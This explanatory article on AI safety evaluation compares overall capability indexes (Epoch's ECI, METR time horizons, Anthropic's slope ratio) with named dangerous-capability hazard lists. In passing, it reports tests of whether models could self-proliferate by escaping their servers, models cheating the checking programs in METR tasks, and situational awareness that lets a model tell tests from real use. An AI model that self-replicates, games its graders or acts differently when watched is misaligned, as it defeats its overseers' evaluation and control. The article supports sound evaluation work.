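# Overall capability trends and named hazard lists in AI safety evaluation

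## Two ways of judging how dangerous an AI system is

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems to learn what they can do, how they tend to behave and what harm could result. Most of the work concerns general-purpose systems, especially the large language models that people use as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Developers test these models before release, and government institutes and independent organisations also test them.

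Evaluators judge danger in two main ways. Some measure how capable AI systems are overall and how fast their capabilities are growing. Others test a system for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Large developers commonly do both, but there is no agreement on how much weight each deserves.

### Basic terms

An evaluation is any systematic assessment of an AI system's performance, abilities, weaknesses or likely effects. One common kind is a benchmark, a standardised test that gives every system the same tasks, usually with a numerical score, so that evaluators can compare the results. Other evaluations have no fixed set of questions. In red-teaming, people act as adversaries and try to get harmful results out of a system. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with a model's help and another without it,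 and the experimenters compare how far each group gets.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, defines a capability as what a system can do, and how well, under particular conditions. The conditions matter because the same model can do more with better instructions, more time or more tools. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step made it considerably better. A low score may therefore only mean that the testers failed to draw out the ability.

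Propensity is what a system tends to do with its capabilities. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email and still refuse nearly every request for one. Alignment, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, is the propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Capability and propensity need separate tests, since a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned, while a misaligned model that ignores its instructions may be too weak to do much harm.

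Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. It depends on the system's capability and propensity, and on who has the system, what they want, what else they would need and what obstacles they face.

### Why capability alone is not risk

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a "gate" and a "ladder" to distinguish an AI system's capability from its risk. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is everything that actor can use to reach it, including money, expertise, materials, staff and access. An AI system adds rungs to the ladder. A state laboratory that already has most of the ladder may need only the few rungs a model can supply. A novice with the same model may remain far below the gate, because a model can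 explain uranium enrichment, for example, but cannot supply the centrifuges.

In one biology experiment that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI help had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Both results can be right, because carrying out a protocol takes several steps beyond writing it. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about how much the models of late 2026 would help.

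Safeguards also affect how much risk a capable model poses. A company can add filters, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous requests, and so offer a more capable model at about the same risk as its predecessor.

Good behaviour does not guarantee low risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but gets hired for harder climbs in more remote places. People give a more capable model more freedom and watch it less closely, and its rare failures can do more damage.

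### The two approaches

Overall capability is how well a system does across many kinds of task, summarised in one score. Evaluators who measure it fit a score to each model from its results on many benchmarks, then plot the scores against time. The capability trend is the path of those scores, especially their rate of growth. Because a trend requires a series of models, findings of this kind usually concern a company or the whole industry.

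A named hazard is a specific dangerous capability that a policy or law lists as something to test for. (In general risk management, "hazard" covers any event or activity that could cause harm.) Evaluators who use named hazards start from a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, and by what steps. They work out which abilities those steps require, test the system for them, and compare the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability or pace of progress that calls for stronger safeguards. They then give a separate verdict for each hazard on whether the system has that capability.

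In practice the two approaches overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes broad benchmarks as a way to decide how much hazard testing a model needs. According to its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a developer may first compare a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model is broadly weaker, the developer can often stop there. If it is stronger and may be near a threshold, the developer tests for the particular skills whose absence experts think is holding attackers back, or simulates large parts of an attack with human participants. The initial comparison is reliable only to the extent that general ability predicts dangerous ability.

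Anthropic's list also includes a trend. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates research, and one way to meet it is for the pace of overall AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of that automation. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026, a day after stating that its newest model did not meet it. Anthropic based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models.

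### One model under each approach

Claude Mythos Preview shows how different the two kinds of information are.

The model scored above its predecessors' trend line on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of a public index that combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. By this measure, the company's capability growth had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts divided the earlier period from the recent one. Anthropic attributed the gain to its human researchers and did not know whether the faster pace would last.

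The model's results on the named hazards were mixed. It could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. For known weapons of these kinds, the company found it hard to be confident either way and applied strong safeguards.

The overall trend can reveal an unusual jump in capability and help estimate whether the next one will come in three years or three months. Deciding which defences to strengthen now, such as those against biological threats or cyberattacks, requires the hazard results.

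Anthropic kept the model from general release, mostly because of its skill at hacking, and gave selected partners access for defensive security work. The company noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision, and the version in force since July 2026 still has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic had nevertheless tested for this hazard in a separate part of its assessment.

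### Origins

Tests for specific dangerous abilities in language models emerged in early 2023. Before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether either model could self-proliferate, meaning break out of the computer it runs on, earn money, rent servers and run more AI systems on them. OpenAI and its outside evaluators also tested GPT-4 on hacking and buying certain chemicals.

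In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits, turned such trials into a general scheme. They were after harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which few existing evaluations aimed at. They proposed two sets of tests, one for dangerous capabilities and one for the propensity to use them harmfully. Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries:

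- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating people
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- planning over long periods
- developing AI systems
- situational awareness, meaning that a model knows what it is and can distinguish a test from real use
- self-proliferation

The list mixes specific hazards, such as acquiring weapons, with general abilities, such as long-range planning. Almost any difficult job requires long-range planning, so a test of it comes close to measuring overall capability. The paper describes the list as incomplete. It leaves out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, though it accepts that these might matter too. As a rule of thumb, it suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under this rule, a model's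 good behavior so far is not enough reason to dismiss a dangerous ability. The developer also needs strong evidence that the good behavior will continue, and strong controls against misuse.

Company policies followed within months. In September 2023 Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), this version set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not get the safeguards ready in time. A promise to take a stated step if a model reaches a stated capability is called an "if-then commitment". By April 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published their own frameworks, and during 2025 twelve companies published or updated one. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European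 Union later built on these documents.

Over the same period, people also used rougher signs of a model's general capability. One is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which the developer knows before testing it. Bengio and colleagues list it among the factors for sorting models into risk tiers. Another is performance on broad benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that general-knowledge tests can catch jumps in ability that specialised tests miss, and that many developers decide in advance how large an improvement will trigger fuller testing.

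Shevlane and colleagues also used both signs in their 2023 paper. They suggested deciding whether an updated model needs a full new round of dangerous-capability tests by looking at how much extra training it had received or how far its benchmark scores had risen. They also defined the "frontier" of AI partly by the average capabilities of the best existing models, and admitted in a footnote that such an average would involve many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them. Later single-score indexes are attempts to make those calls by formula.

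By 2026, test saturation had become another reason to look at trends. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most concrete tests, scoring too high for them to distinguish between strong models. The company had to rely more on performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on the impressions of staff who used the model.

### What the dispute turns on

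Using the capability trend to measure danger assumes that danger rises with overall capability. This assumption has some support. The Frontier Model Forum holds that general skills such as mathematical and scientific reasoning correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields. Shevlane and colleagues point out that extreme harm is hard to cause (even well-funded terrorist groups usually fail), so a model that is good at many things offers more ways to cause it. CSIS disagrees, arguing that danger has risen much faster in hacking, which is done entirely on computers, than in biology or nuclear weapons, where an attacker still needs materials and facilities. The assumption could also hold on average over several years and still be wrong for any given model.

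Anyone who relies on named hazards assumes instead that a list can cover the hazards that matter. The people who drew up the 2023 list did not think it covered them all. They warned that nobody can foresee every route to disaster, especially with highly capable models that may find routes of their own. A defender of lists can reply that a list need not be complete at first, provided that people add new hazards before those hazards do serious damage. Whether people can do so in time depends partly on the pace of overall progress, so that pace matters even to someone who would rather work from a list.

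The third claim is that **a warning must make clear what to do**. If so, named hazards have a clear advantage, since finding that a model can help with biological weapons suggests filtering biological requests, while a steeper growth curve suggests no response that specific. But people sometimes act on general signs. Early in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was still in training and looked likely to be very capable in general, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely.

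## Overall capability: what the single scores measure

Tracking AI capability over several years requires a score that stays useful throughout, and ordinary benchmarks rarely last that long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most reach saturation within a few years of release and some within months. Hard tests can't distinguish between weak models. The first GPT model and its much better successor, GPT-2, would both get zero on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. No single test could rank those two models and also rank the models of 2026.

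Two organisations have built scores that get around this. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one index. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, uses its own set of tasks and expresses a model's ability in hours of human work.

### One scale for many tests

Schools have long faced the same problem with pupils who sit different exams. One solution is item response theory, which models the chance that someone answers a question correctly. This chance depends on the person's ability, the question's difficulty, and the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Statisticians estimate all these values together from the table of right and wrong answers. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes how to apply the theory to AI, with tasks in place of exam questions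 and AI systems in place of pupils.

Ho and colleagues use a simpler relative of it. Their formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which serves as the discrimination parameter. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, a model two units above it 88%, and a model one unit below it 27%.

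An example with made-up numbers shows how this puts two models, Old and New, on one scale even though they have no test in common. Old was tested only on an easy benchmark and New only on a hard one, but a third model, Bridge, was tested on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Bridge | 88% | 27% |
| New | – | 73% |

If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both slopes are 1, Old's score of 50% puts it at 0, and Bridge's 88% puts it at 2. Bridge scored 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark is one unit above Bridge, at 3. New scored 73% on the hard benchmark, so New is one unit above it, at 4. New is therefore four units more capable than Old and should score about 98% on the easy benchmark, which it never took.

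But the answer depends on the slope. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put the benchmark at 2.5 and New at 3. Bridge's score isn't enough to determine the slope, because one model of known capability fixes only one point on the curve.

Fitting real data therefore requires many models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

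The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise in fitted capabilities over the years is a real finding and not a product of the formula.

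One weakness is that the method uses each model's average score on a whole benchmark, whereas standard item response theory uses the result on each question, which is often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give the same questions about twice the weight in the fit. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

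### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a public score that Epoch AI builds with this method and updates regularly. Epoch takes its data from benchmarks it runs itself, independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. Developers may publish only flattering results, so Epoch relies on its own tests and the leaderboards to limit that bias. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Epoch launched the index with nearly 40 benchmarks and keeps adding more, including seven announced in July in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

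Epoch sets the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The scale has no maximum. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point difference represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

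For example, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, which Epoch AI scores at 142, got 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly without anyone retesting the model. Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version, aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores because fitting the index to different data gives a different scale.

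Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November 2026, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The index separates generations of models well but is much less useful for ranking close competitors, so the exact order at the top usually means little. In June an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, as ProPakistani reported, and the uncertainty in a score tends to be larger than that. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 147, with a 90% interval from about 145 to 148.5, and the interval for the older o1-mini ran from 133 to 138.

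### How METR measures a time horizon

A reader can't tell from an ECI score of 150 what a model can do. METR's measure is easier to picture because its unit is human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

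METR starts with a set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range in length from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result.

To measure how long each task takes people, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length (for two attempts, the square root of the product of the two times). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's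 estimate instead.

Each model then tries every task, usually six to eight times, and every try counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the checking program, and correct the scores where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But METR measures a task's difficulty by the time it takes humans, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the AI scores.

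If the fit gives a model an h of 4 hours and a β of 2/3, its odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. On a 4-hour task the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. A 30-minute task is an eighth as long, so the odds are 8^(2/3), which is 4 to 1, or 80%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. On a 32-hour task, eight times as long as h, the odds are 1 to 4, and the model should succeed 20% of the time. In general the 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter curve means a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

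GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that its average success rate is 50% on tasks that take people about that long. The chance of success on any one task can be very different. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results across runs on the rest.

### The latest horizons, and where the tasks run out

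GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. By the end of 2025 the record was about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 then raised it to about 12. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

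The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model failed. A test can locate a model's limit only if it has enough tasks above and below that limit. METR (2026) had already enlarged its set in January from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that was enough for only a few months. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Adding long tasks is slow and expensive, partly because specialists have to be timed doing them. Two timed attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

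On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Before the update, METR's chart had shown a doubling about every four months.

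### How much the horizon depends on method

In March 2026 METR tested how much its results depended on its own choices and found that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the results depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. Confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions for this reason alone.

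Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the set, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over 7, mainly because the model had done extremely well on a handful of long public tasks about optimising AI systems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate. *How to game the METR plot* had already argued that success on a few long tasks could raise a model's horizon considerably.

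The time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR reran the fit as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were strictly better than its real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve. There are too few long tasks to correct this, so the flatter curve falls more slowly at that end and reaches 50% at a longer task length. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

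Task lengths are also measured imprecisely. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

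Correcting some errors raises the horizons. METR's task lengths leave out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every method in the reanalysis. That makes sense, because an error that doubles every model's horizon doesn't change the growth rate. A bias that gets worse as tasks get longer would change it. For instance, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

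Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question whether equal multiples of METR's time horizon always mean equal progress. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

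### Is one number enough?

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, but they used one because it was the simplest thing to try. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a model's capability number, together with the benchmark's difficulty and slope, accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. With a lower cut-off of 25 scores, the average was 71%.

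They also compared their capability scores with METR's horizons. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the median of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare accounted for 62%. Their conversion formula gives GPT-4 about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours, close to METR's figures of 4 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes.

Benchmark scores share a strong common factor, but some of that agreement would appear even if different skills had little to do with each other. Among children aged 3 to 15, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both grow with age, but a tall ten-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one. Similarly, newer AI models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate across models released over several years. This matters little when measuring how far the field has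 moved since 2023, but much more when using a model's high overall score as evidence about one particular skill.

Models of similar overall strength differ on a second factor. Greg Burnham of Epoch applied principal components analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which scores vary most, to essentially the same data. Two dimensions explained most of the variation. The first was close to Ho and colleagues' capability score. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because models high on it are good at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models at the time. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their prediction errors. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

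Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index. For example, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 would be as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. These indexes keep some of the information that the single score loses, at least in fields with enough benchmarks.

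Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to say how much better one model is than another, people need a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree means the same rise in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property, and adding more indexes would not fix that. A higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but a small rise in score could reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse.

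Epoch's claim that ten points are equally impressive anywhere on the scale depends on fitting a logistic curve, which makes the points evenly spaced. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the curves to match and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an empirical example of the same problem. Lewis's objection has little effect on claims about which models are better, but it seriously weakens claims about how much faster capability is growing, such as those based on the slope ratio.

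### Clean tasks and messy work

Both measures draw heavily on tasks that, unlike most jobs, have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Both could therefore overrate models in the same way, so the close match between Epoch's index and METR's horizons is weaker evidence than it looks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the overrating. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task their models can complete in real work inside the companies. Naam compared these estimates with the horizons predicted from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from converting ECI scores to horizons, because the conversion extrapolates beyond the range that METR's older tasks could measure well. Still, the gap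 is far larger than any technical correction that METR considered in March.

METR accepts much of the criticism. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. In its follow-up studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR mainly defends the trend. It found that horizons in other fields were at very different levels but showed similar exponential growth, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

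Epoch AI is more cautious about whether the trend extends to other fields, noting that the measures on which it found faster progress mostly concern programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted these fields, and they can train models in them by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

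Both organisations have since tested messier work directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong gave six leading models tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

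## Overall growth: measuring the rate and detecting acceleration

Calculating a growth rate requires at least two scores and the time between them. If a developer's best model scored 130 in one January and 142 the next, its overall capability grew by an average of one point a month. To find out whether growth has sped up, evaluators divide the recent rate by the earlier one to get the slope ratio.

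A ratio of 1 means that progress continues at a steady pace. At Epoch's original rate of about five points per doubling of METR's time horizon, growth of one point a month doubles the horizon every five months. A ratio of 2 would cut that to two and a half months. Lewis's objection also applies to the ratio, because it treats every point as the same amount of improvement.

### How Anthropic calculates the ratio

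Anthropic introduced the slope ratio in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It started with the AECI, which it had fitted to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. It then plotted its own models' scores against time, keeping only each model's score at its best thinking-time setting and dropping every model that did not outscore the earlier ones.

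Next they chose a breakpoint, a date that divides the earlier period from the recent one. They fitted a straight line to each period and divided the later slope by the earlier one. They did this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the breakpoint matters so much. Suppose a developer's best score rises by exactly one point a month for 18 months, from 100 to 118, and then a new model scores 127 in month 21. For simplicity, each slope is the change between the first and last scores of the period, divided by the number of months between them.

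| Breakpoint | Score then | Rise to 127 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 112 | 15 points in 9 months | 1.7 |
| Month 15 | 115 | 12 points in 6 months | 2 |
| Month 18 | 118 | 9 points in 3 months | 3 |

Every row uses the same scores. The ratio is higher with a later breakpoint because the jump is averaged with fewer months of ordinary growth. The ratio can also fall quickly. If the next model scored 130 in month 24, the ratio for the month-18 breakpoint would drop from 3 to 2.

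Anthropic's actual trend line also had few data points, but the company thought the earlier trend had been steady enough that a real departure from it would be visible.

### Checks on the result

Anthropic repeated the calculation after removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, because any new model might look like a break in the trend when it is released. The company described the ratio as relatively stable, but acknowledged that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. The evidence that the trend had bent upwards was therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

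The index's greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, which included too few hard ones. Most had a difficulty below Mythos Preview's capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model three units above the difficulty should score 95%, and a model four units above it 98%. A few faulty questions could hide that three-point difference. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were large.

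The trend may also have no break at all. An analyst who picks a breakpoint and fits two lines will always get a ratio, even if the difference between the lines is noise. Epoch AI was more cautious when it looked for acceleration across the industry. It compared seven trend shapes, including a single straight line, separate lines for models that reason at length and those that don't, and several smooth curves that steepen over time. Another of the seven added a single breakpoint to the straight line only if the better fit justified the extra complexity.

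### What the test can rule out

Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It had previously looked for signs of this with a set of research tasks that served as rule-out tests. If a model failed, it lacked an ability that the feedback loop would require, but a pass proved little. By April the models were passing, so the tasks could no longer rule anything out. In one task, Mythos Preview made a piece of chip software run 399 times faster. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work.

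The slope ratio is a test for ruling out an AI-driven speedup in progress. Anthropic reasons that if overall capability is growing no faster than before, AI is probably not speeding it up. If growth has accelerated, the cause could be AI, but it could also be more staff, more computing power, better tools or a person's good idea. Analysts then have to investigate the cause and whether the gains mean that future progress will be faster.

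Even a steady trend gives only limited reassurance. AI could be speeding up research while slower growth in computing power offsets the effect. The trend also lags, because a model's score appears only after the research that produced it. If benchmarks are too easy for the newest models, the index may also miss an acceleration.

### The threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets a capability threshold for automated research that either of two conditions can meet. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that Anthropic "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".

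The new pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. The second baseline makes the threshold stricter than a slope ratio of 2, because a company that had a slow year and then returned to its old pace could get a ratio of 2 without exceeding its earlier pace.

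Automation of research or engineering must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the yearly gain has to be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold.

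In April, Anthropic wrote in the system card that it cared about the acceleration due to AI, because hiring or new computers could set off a threshold based only on a company's overall pace. The July policy is less strict about causes and requires only a plausible link to AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes to the policy.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI in April

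Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, although Mythos Preview's slope ratio of between 1.86 and 4.3 might seem to put it at or near the threshold.

The most direct evidence was that people had made the advances. Anthropic interviewed the staff responsible for the gains it could identify and confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the weaker AI models available at the time. This evidence would largely settle the matter for Mythos Preview, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic left the details out of the system card because they would reveal its research, though it gave external reviewers more information.

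The company also pointed out that any help AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only in its successors' scores. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it is not evidence that the model would be slow to accelerate research.

Third, a large gain in staff productivity does not speed up progress by the same amount. The next part gives the arithmetic behind this argument.

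Finally, in the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than claimed or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias because it followed up only positive claims. Such checks would miss any contribution that nobody had noticed.

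### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about fourfold.

The 9-times and 81-times example shows why this need not double progress. Suppose faster staff improve algorithms but do not increase the supply of computing power for training, which still triples each year. Suppose also that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Under a standard economic formula, the pace of discovery then rises with the square root of researchers' output. Staff who get four times as much done make algorithmic progress twice as fast, so the yearly gain from algorithms rises from 3-fold to 9-fold (3 × 3).

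| | Gain from computing power | Gain from algorithms | Total gain in a year | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Staff 4 times as productive | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Staff 9 times as productive | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

A fourfold gain in productivity therefore speeds up progress by half. Doubling it would take a ninefold gain.

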